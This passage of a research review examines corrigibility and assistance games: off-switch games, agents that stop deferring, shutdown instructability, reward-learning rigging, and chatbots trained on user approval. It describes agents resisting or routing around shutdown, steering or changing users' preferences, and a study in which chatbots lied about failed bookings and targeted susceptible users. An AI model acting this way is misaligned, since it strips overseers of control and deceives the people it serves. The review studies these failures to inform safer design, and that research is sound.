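where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which. The risky option is therefore worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent's formula is 2 + 52θ. The agent does not consider that its formula could be wrong.

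A faulty agent values the risky option at 2 if θ is 0 and at 54 if θ is 1, so it prefers that option whatever it learns about θ. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and she loses 50, which lowers her expected return by 2.5. Even if she earned the maximum of 2 in the other 95% of cases, her average would be −0.6.

Adding a shutdown order halfway along the risky path doesn't help. The agent can update correctly on the order, but continuing looks better than shutting down under every value of θ it considers, so it treats the order as a mistake.

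If the designer instead hard-codes the agent to shut down when told to, she can first order the safe option and then order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path anyway. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so her expected return is 0.9. The return improves because the shutdown code doesn't depend on the faulty reward function.

That protection fails if the agent can avoid the states in which she can order a shutdown. The agent would have to obey the order, and it predicts that she will sometimes give it by mistake, so it takes a route around those states. Her expected return is then negative again.

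Carey considers two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes a faulty agent stop, but it also makes a working agent shut down instead of doing anything useful. The designer can instead give the agent, when it reaches the shutdown state, exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected. This restores the 0.9 if the detour has even a small disadvantage for the agent, but if the detour has a small benefit, perhaps because the agent can reuse the parts of the shutdown mechanism, the agent takes it.

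The agent's uncertainty could also cover the possibility of a sign error. If it assigned a probability of 90% to the correct formula and 10% to the wrong one, it would value the risky option at 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 54 = −39.6 when θ is 1, and it would choose the safe option. This works for errors that the designer has thought of, but Carey argues that no practical agent can be uncertain about everything that might matter, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, together with an agent that has no reason to remove or avoid it. His game shows that a single error can defeat the original guarantee, although the 10% and the loss of 50 are only illustrative.

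### What happens when the agent has learned enough?

Even an agent with the right list of objectives may stop deferring as it learns. In the simple case above, the agent gains (r − p)x by deferring. If the person is right 95% of the time, that gain disappears once the agent is 95% sure. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent that has learned all it can from a person has no more reason to let her decide.

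*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as part of a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization), which raised it, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (Russell's group at Berkeley). The article gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. This AI has a reason to ask people about colours, but not to let them stop it from making paperclips.

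The agent might disable the switch even before it has finished learning what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the agent can learn this only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it could disable the switch, learn what she wants from them and then decide for itself. In the hotel example with 2% misleading answers, asking Alice and obeying her earns about 39.7. Observing her until her preference is certain and then choosing would earn 40.5, if observing carried no penalty.

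One reply is that such an agent no longer needs to defer. If it has learned her objective, it overrules her only when she is mistaken, and she is better off on average. Milli and colleagues' theorem for the supervision POMDP supports this if the agent's model is right. Critics respond that people want an off switch because the model could be wrong. The reply assumes that value learning has succeeded, so it can't show that the switch would work as a backup when value learning fails.

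Some defenders also doubt that the agent would become certain, because a person's behaviour often fits several objectives. However, this uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer only if the person's orders could reduce it. If two objectives predict exactly the same behaviour, including the same shutdown orders, an order to stop gives the agent no evidence about which objective is right, so its uncertainty between them gives it no reason to obey.

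A better reason for the agent to keep deferring is that she may know something about the world that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that knows her utility function exactly could still choose an action she knows would be disastrous. However well the folder assistant knows her preferences, it hasn't heard about the client's phone call, so it should treat an order to stop as evidence about the world. Deference therefore stays useful as long as she has private information that affects the decision. This offers less protection against an agent that observes nearly everything she observes and much more.

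The disagreement is therefore partly about the purpose of an off switch. If the purpose is to let a well-designed agent use the person's knowledge, the agent may reasonably stop deferring when she knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. But the agent must obey even when its own calculations favour disobedience if the switch is there to protect her from errors in its design.

### Defining control by what the agent does

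Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control in terms of an agent's behaviour and do not require it to be uncertain. They consider an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever she tells it to, even in situations where she wouldn't normally give that order.
- *Vigilance*: the agent makes sure that she requests a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting it continue is worse on average than stopping it.
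- *Caution*: shutting the agent down leaves her with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

The third condition rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that stopping it would always be worse than letting it continue. Even a vigilant person would never switch off such an agent.

Together, the conditions guarantee that, on average, the agent doesn't leave her worse off than the neutral outcome. She asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and it does, so her average utility is no lower than if the agent always shut down. By the third condition, always shutting down gives her an average utility of at least 0.

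Carey and Everitt contrast this with *shutdown alignment*, which requires only that the agent shut down when it should, whether or not the user asks. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. The chatbot stops when it should, but the user has no control over it, and it would always fail her if she came to want only its obedience.

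This distinction clarifies the dispute about fully updated agents. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent in an assistance game is shutdown aligned if it has learned a person's values, can control its own shutdown and knows everything she observes, and if she never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Such an agent may do what is best for her without obeying her. They also prove that, under further conditions, an aligned agent that is still uncertain about her values must follow her orders if she is vigilant.

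Another of their theorems gives a reason to want obedience anyway. An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it would still leave the human no worse off than shutting down would, however her values and behaviour changed, as long as she stayed vigilant. An agent that is merely aligned with her present values is not guaranteed to do this if she changes her mind.

Carey and Everitt compare four ways to build an agent that a person can control:

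| Method | What the agent maximizes | Main requirement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | its usual reward, with compensation if she orders a shutdown | indifference to the order keeps her vigilant, and the agent can always still obey | the agent may create helper programs that don't shut down |
| Causal indifference | rewards for both possible orders, ignoring its own influence on which one she gives | indifference to the order keeps her vigilant and the agent cautious | the agent has no reason to keep her properly informed |
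| Assistance game (CIRL) | her expected utility | the agent learns her values and knows what she observes | the agent may disobey if its prior is wrong or she makes mistakes |
| Constrained optimization | any chosen reward, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution | some policy meets all three conditions | checking vigilance and caution exactly requires her true utility function |

The last method, Carey and Everitt's own proposal, gives the strongest guarantee but is circular because it relies on the human's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could have the agent maximize it and would have much less need for her instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her or penalizing actions that are hard to reverse. They don't show that these would make her vigilant in every case, as the theorem requires.

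Vigilance is especially hard when the human sees little of the agent's work. In the CUDA example, she may trust an empty log too much and let the agent continue when stopping it would be better on average. She isn't vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, though her decision is sensible given what she believes. She could become vigilant by always ordering a shutdown, but then the agent would be useless.

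### Giving deference its own reward

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* tries to give people more control by having the agent expect them to teach. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead rewards deference directly. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five components, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. *Deference*: 1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
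2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: 1 if everything the agent tells her is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty for changing how well a set of auxiliary goals can be met.
5. *The task*: the ordinary value of the outcome, between −B and B.

Call the weights α₁ to α₅. Waiting instead of acting alone adds 2α₁ to the total. Acting alone can gain at most 2α₃ in truthfulness, α₄ in low impact and 2Bα₅ in the task. Nayebi therefore requires

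α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

With this and two similar conditions, he proves that every optimal agent waits in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. The result holds even if the person makes mistakes, and it avoids the dependence on what each side observes that Garber and colleagues found. It is true almost by construction, because the agent receives a large reward for waiting.

In their file-deletion game, an agent that always waits earns an average return of 1 instead of 7/4, so the guarantee lowers the return by 3/4. Nayebi's version of the game also lets the agent send messages. If the agent truthfully names the type of code and the human understands the message, the average return rises to 2, and the agent can defer without losing any return.

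The design would also handle Carey's sign error better if the error were in the task component, because that component has too little weight to make the agent act without approval. A sign error in the deference component would push the agent to act without approval. But whether the agent waited is much easier to specify and check than everything a person wants, so the proposal is close to the separate safety module that Carey recommended.

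The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. Nayebi extends it to agents that act repeatedly, learn the components imperfectly and create helper programs that inherit the same five values. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed a term that grows with the discount factor γ. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, and the conditions on the weights make the term larger than 9α₄ · γ/(1 − γ). The margin can therefore exceed the term only if γ is below 0.1, so the theorem covers only agents that value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one.

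The bound on the probability of a violation also multiplies the agent's errors by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

where T is the number of steps. For γ below 0.1 and ten steps, this factor exceeds one billion, so the bound is informative only if the errors are extremely small. An agent might behave well under much looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

Waiting for approval doesn't ensure a good result either. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still harm the person on average, and his guarantee that the agent will benefit her assumes she is vigilant. His third component rewards true messages but doesn't explicitly require complete ones, so the folder assistant could leave out the broken links and still earn the full reward for truthfulness. In theory, the task component would give it a reason to mention them if they affected her decision. But for today's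 language models, Nayebi suggests using an ordinary RLHF reward for that component, which can favour work that only looks good to her.

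## Can the agent gain by changing what the person says or wants?

An agent trained on a person's approval can gain by making its work look better than it is. It may also be able to change her answers, for example by wording a question so that she is likely to ask for something easy, or to change what she wants. Whether it gains by doing so depends on how the designer connects what she says to the agent's objective.

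### Her answer as the objective or as evidence

Suppose the person is equally likely to name objective A or objective B. The agent earns 10 for serving A if A is right, 4 for serving B if B is right, and 0 for serving the wrong objective. It can ask her neutrally or steer her into saying "A" regardless of what she wants.

An *adopting agent* takes whatever the person ends up saying as its objective. An *inferring agent* assumes that she already wants either A or B and treats her answer as evidence about which.

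| | Asks neutrally | Steers her to say "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting agent | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 10 |
| Inferring agent | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |

If an agent that infers what the person wants steers her into saying "A", her answer is no longer evidence of what she wants, because she would have said "A" whether she wanted A or B. Serving A is still the agent's best choice, but half the time she wanted B.

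The same holds for weaker pressure. If steering works with probability s and she otherwise says what she wants, the adopting agent's expected value is 7 + 3s and the inferring agent's is 7 − 2s. Even slight pressure therefore raises the first and lowers the second.

The inferring agent needs a prior over her wants and a model of how likely each answer is, given what she wants and how the agent asked. It can't get these from her answers alone, since behaviour doesn't separate wants from beliefs and mistakes. If the model is wrong, the protection can fail. For example, one part of a program might predict her answers, including the effect of steering, while another part interprets every answer as if she had given it freely. The program predicts that steering will make her say "A" and that it will then be sure she wants A, so it steers her, expecting 10, but gets 5.

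An agent that uses one consistent model for both jobs can't make that mistake, because it expects its belief to stay at 50% on average whatever it does. But if the model omits the effect of steering, the agent expects 7 whether or not it steers, so it has no reason to avoid steering.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) described how an agent's pursuit of its current values conflicts with learning new ones, which gives it a motive to manipulate the learning. He developed the idea in a series of online posts in 2017. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave it a full mathematical treatment for agents that learn their objective while acting on it.

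They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent chooses a policy π to maximize

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

where R(h) is the return of the whole history under R. The policy affects the return R(h), as it should, but it may also affect which reward function the agent ends up with.

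A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers facts about the environment μ. Formally, there has to be a fixed rule P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can then change how much it learns about μ, but not which objective is right. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent will learn is the same under every policy, and *riggable* if the agent can change that average through its choice of policy.

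Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Being a banker earns 10 if that is the child's objective, and being a doctor earns 1 if that is. The classification depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If they agree and the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Either parent will reveal the same fact.
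- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Each parent says "banker" half the time, but when the two disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her reduced the return by 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. The agent accepts a result that is worse under every objective it might adopt so that it can adopt the easier one, which Armstrong and colleagues call *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions that preserves weighted averages makes the best policy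 sacrifice reward in this way.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can first reverse its objective, so that it scores when its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because "white wins" and "black wins" each still have a probability of one half of being the objective. But the agent reverses its objective, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

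A partial converse is that any unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process with a large enough set of possible environments. However, the equivalent process may have strange objectives. For the child with four equally likely combinations, the reward in one such process is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents say "banker". Any hint about what one parent will say can also make the original process riggable.

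### Asking what she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, if an agent is told to pursue whatever objective a person writes in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the objective itself. But if its objective is what the person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

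They tested this on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Every step reduced the return by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's objective was the answer it would have heard if it had walked straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Return it expects | Return by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's return |
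|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows the answer but has to hear it before it can adopt the objective. In the second row, it avoids the question because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career.

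The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by design, because the researchers chose a default behaviour that made the mother the authority. In practice, the designer would have to choose a default and give the agent a good model of what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to decide a lot in advance.

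Assistance games avoid rigging by assumption, because chance draws θ before anyone acts. The agent can hide θ from itself but can't change it.

### If she has no preference until someone asks

There may be no fixed fact about what a person wants for the agent to find. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017) cites a 1950 survey of Americans in which 36% agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States when asked this first, and 73% agreed when first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union. If the two groups were comparable, the order of the questions would have changed the answers of at least 37% of people.

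For those people, there may be no fact about what they wanted before anyone asked. A designer can still write a rule, such as averaging their answers across both question orders or using what they would say after a week's thought. Such a rule makes the agent's learning uninfluenceable, but it partly creates the objective instead of uncovering it. Two designers could choose different rules with no fact about the person to show that either rule was wrong. If the rule accepts the person's answer to whichever question the agent asks first, the agent is again an adopting agent.

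### Whose preferences count when they change?

An agent may also change what the person wants, not just what she says. If it can make someone who wants B really want A, she will be satisfied with A afterwards. The agent earns 10 by her later preferences and 0 by her earlier ones.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic reward MDP*. In this model θ becomes part of what changes over time:

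T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how she judges an action, including her beliefs and emotions. One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, three exposures total 100, so over three or more steps it does best to convert him.

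No policy is best by both of Bob's possible sets of preferences, a problem Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*. The model can't resolve this ambiguity. The same numbers could describe a change most people would welcome. How the influence happens may not settle the question either. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what would follow if a pleasant ten-minute conversation and brainwashing became the same thing.

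Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose:

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those she has at that step | rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | those she has at the end | ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | those she has at the start | can lock her into them |
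| Natural shifts | those she would have had without the agent | gives up on helping her improve them |
| Constrained real-time reward | those she has at that step, but the agent may not affect how they develop | often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | those she has at that step, and the agent looks no further ahead | still allows quick forms of influence |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designer considers correct | the designer has to choose the set |
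| ParetoUD | all the sets she could have, and none may rate the result below inaction | may permit only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximize clicks come close to optimizing real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for chatbots to optimizing final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

An agent can have a reason to change a person even if it scores everything by her initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step at −10.

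A shorter planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can change irreversibly from one to the other. They prove that if the average real-time reward per step is higher after the change than the agent could achieve without it, changing her is optimal over a long enough horizon. For example, a change that loses 100 at first and then gains 1 per step yields a net gain after 100 steps. A short horizon removes that incentive but can create others. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now and erodes her trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

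Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples, and some of the eight objectives might do well in particular applications. They also point out that people help each other acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count. The guarantees in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* don't cover this problem, because the assistant there can't influence the person's preferences.

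### Learning from someone who is still learning

Preferences can also appear to change when the person is only finding out what she likes. A new user of a film service may try several genres before she discovers that she prefers thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from her choices while she is still learning. She sees her rewards, but the observer sees only her choices. Chan and colleagues had studied how to assist such a person in bandit problems. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues instead try to infer her reward function, and they also cover problems with several states.

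The paper first assumes only that she is a *no-regret learner*. Her regret is how much less she earned than she would have by acting optimally throughout, and its average per round must shrink towards zero. The observer can then guess that her best option is the one she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than her regret. If her total regret after T rounds is √T, the observer loses at most 11 over 100 rounds, or 0.11 per round, and at most about 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds. With several states, the observer remembers her last choice in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

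The observer can't learn much else from such a person. If she always picks thrillers, she may like only thrillers or like all genres equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method recovers her full reward function, however long the observer watches. If a service has learned only her favourite genre, it has no basis for choosing what else to offer her when it runs out of thrillers.

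The observer can learn more if she chooses by the Boltzmann formula and her estimates of the rewards become accurate quickly enough, because how often she picks a worse option then depends on how much worse it is. The observer counts how often she picks each option and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Suppose β is 1 and thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies to her, so that she eventually picks thrillers 73% of the time. If she chose evenly for her first 100 films and at the 73% rate after that, the observer would typically infer a difference of 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000.

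Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error in the inferred rewards goes to zero under these assumptions. The observer has to know β, and the bound is weak when the person rarely picks some options. They leave open whether tighter bounds hold for predicting the person's choice probabilities or best option.

These guarantees also assume that the observer only watches. A film service decides what appears on her screen, so her choices partly reflect what it showed her. If it promotes thrillers from the start, she may never try the comedies she would have preferred.

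### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A thumbs-up button turns a chatbot into something close to an adopting agent, because training rewards whatever gets the thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training produces. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and the researchers retrained it on the conversations that had received especially good or bad feedback. There were about 128,000 opening prompts of four kinds:

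- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist. It learned to encourage them.
- Users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. It learned to leave out the risks.
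- Users asked about politics. It learned to agree strongly with whatever they believed, including extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbot didn't need a long planning horizon to learn it. The same training also worsened the behaviour of larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then let only some users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved well with nearly everyone else.

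A large majority of sensible users doesn't prevent this. Suppose harmful encouragement earns 1 more than good advice from a susceptible user and 1 less from anyone else. Encouraging everybody changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. Encouraging only the 2% who are susceptible raises the average by 0.02. The average still rises as long as the chatbot mistakes fewer than about one in fifty of the other users for susceptible ones.

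The remedies Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original one even without the added examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them, which is harder to detect.

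They also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although its training had not included written reasoning. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

No real users took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated ones susceptible. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce this behavior if such users exist, but not how common such users are or how often current chatbots behave this way. Wen and colleagues' study with human evaluators makes the general effect more credible, but it didn't test whether a model targets susceptible people. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

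## How well do these methods work with real algorithms and ordinary language?

Most guarantees for assistance games concern optimal policies, and most examples have only a few states and objectives. In larger tasks, a program has to find a good policy in a reasonable time, and people will give it instructions in ordinary language.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. A problem is in *NP* if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. *PSPACE* contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *NEXP* resembles NP but allows exponentially more time for the check. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs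 to the class.

A partially observable assistance game has the same structure as a decentralized POMDP, in which several parties with separate observations work towards one reward. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more parties and a limited number of steps. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

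The difficulty comes from the number of possible policies. Suppose each party has two actions and receives one of two observations after each step. A policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the party could have received so far. Over ten steps there are 1,023 such sequences, so each party has 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸, and there are about 10⁶¹⁶ pairs of policies.

A single decision-maker can replace its whole history with one belief about the hidden state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that parties with separate observations generally have no such summary. The agent's best action depends on what the person will do, which depends on observations that only she has seen.

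If the two pooled everything they observed, they could act as one decision-maker, and the problem would become an ordinary POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) confirms that the problem stays PSPACE-hard even with full information sharing. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

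Nearly optimal policies are also hard to find. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) showed in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, for several kinds of POMDP, fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a result within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the best one. Garber and colleagues proved that even in the off-switch game with private observations, which has only one decision to make, deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given return is NP-complete.

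All these results concern the worst case. A method may still work well on the tasks people care about, but the designer has to find that out by testing it.

### An assistant that has to guess the house

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method, AssistanceZero, in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each either empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. The reward parameter θ is the finished house. An action earns 1 if it brings the grid closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away.

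Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the person, which reduced the problem to a single-agent POMDP, and first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The assistant built almost nothing. They think the reward was too noisy to learn from, because it also depended on the person's actions and even a sensible guess about the house could be wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks lost reward. For example, an assistant that places the right block one time in ten gets an average reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per block, while doing nothing gets 0. It therefore stops building before it has learned to predict the house.

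Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, as did an extra training signal for correct blocks. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search over future moves. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game, both depend on θ, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict them. From everything that has happened so far, the network produces four outputs:

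- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the remaining return
- a probability for each kind of block at each location in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person could take next.

The third output uses only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities instead of a list of all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of any single action. If the network gives wood a probability of 70% at an empty location, placing wood there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

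To choose an action, the program simulates many possible continuations:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions with high estimated returns and promising ones it has rarely tried.
2. It draws the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the new grid and averages the reward over the predicted houses.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, where it uses the network's estimate of the remaining return.
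5. It uses the result to update the estimated returns of the actions that led there.

The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the returns that followed, the true house and the person's actual actions. This requires a large collection of known objectives. Laidlaw and colleagues used houses that people had built in Minecraft and other researchers had recorded.

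They tested each assistant on 1,000 episodes with houses it had not seen in training, alongside a simulated person who imitated real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best combination of changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
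| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row shows that extra computation during the task does not explain the advantage over PPO.

### Rational builders and real ones

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the person. Two chose actions to maximize reward, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted real players' actions poorly. They also built much too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes when working alone, while real players finished 25%.

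Three other models imitated recordings of five people over 18 sessions. They predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best model finished 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for human players. The last three models combined imitation with search. They predicted actions nearly as well as the imitation models and built at about the same speed as people.

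Assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing human models performed worst overall when Laidlaw and colleagues paired them with the other human models. Much of the theory of value learning assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, and this result is a reason to check that assumption against data before using it for long tasks.

With the best simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house. An assistant that predicted the person's next action, much as code-completion tools do, built 2.3%. Further training on an expert helper's actions raised this to 2.9%. The experiment doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained with RLHF. This was partly because a rater would struggle to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful.

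In a study, sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones itself.

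This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a task with a vast number of possible objectives. But the participants could see the plan as a transparent overlay, both players could see the whole grid, and only θ was hidden. The study therefore didn't test what happens when the person misjudges the agent's work or knows something about the world that the agent misses.

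### Two guarantees from July 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* covers only repeated one-step rounds, but guarantees about 63% of the best possible reward in the long run. The main obstacle is again the number of policy pairs. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each party, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion.

The paper reduces the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that assigns a response to each of the person's actions. A fixed menu determines her best choice for each preference. Adding an item helps less when the menu already contains good ones. For example, a command that archives drafts is valuable on an empty menu but adds nothing if another command already does the same. This property, called *submodularity*, lets an efficient algorithm find a menu with at least 63% of the value of the best one.

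The assistant doesn't need a list of the person's possible preferences. It keeps a separate record for each of her actions and learns which responses to that action earn the most reward. However, the assistant has no private information in this model, and the paper leaves open how to extend the guarantee to tasks with many steps.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies when a robot can identify the person's goal from a single action. It proves that a person who teaches and a robot that expects to be taught form an optimal policy pair for the whole game if the best teaching actions for each goal differ from those for every other goal and teaching does not reduce the reward. A program can then find the robot's policy about as quickly as if it already knew the goal.

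The first condition is hard to meet because it requires at least as many distinct actions as goals. The paper's block-building example has two of each. The Minecraft task has just over 20,000 actions, so a single action cannot identify one of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

The proof also assumes a perfectly rational person. In the block example, suppose the robot starts out 25% sure of the shape the person wants, and she makes the correct teaching move. If the robot assumes she is perfectly rational, it becomes certain. By the paper's formulas, a robot that assumes β = 5 becomes about 86% sure, but one that assumes β = 1 becomes only 40% sure and builds the other shape. The paper tests the method only on this example and without human participants.

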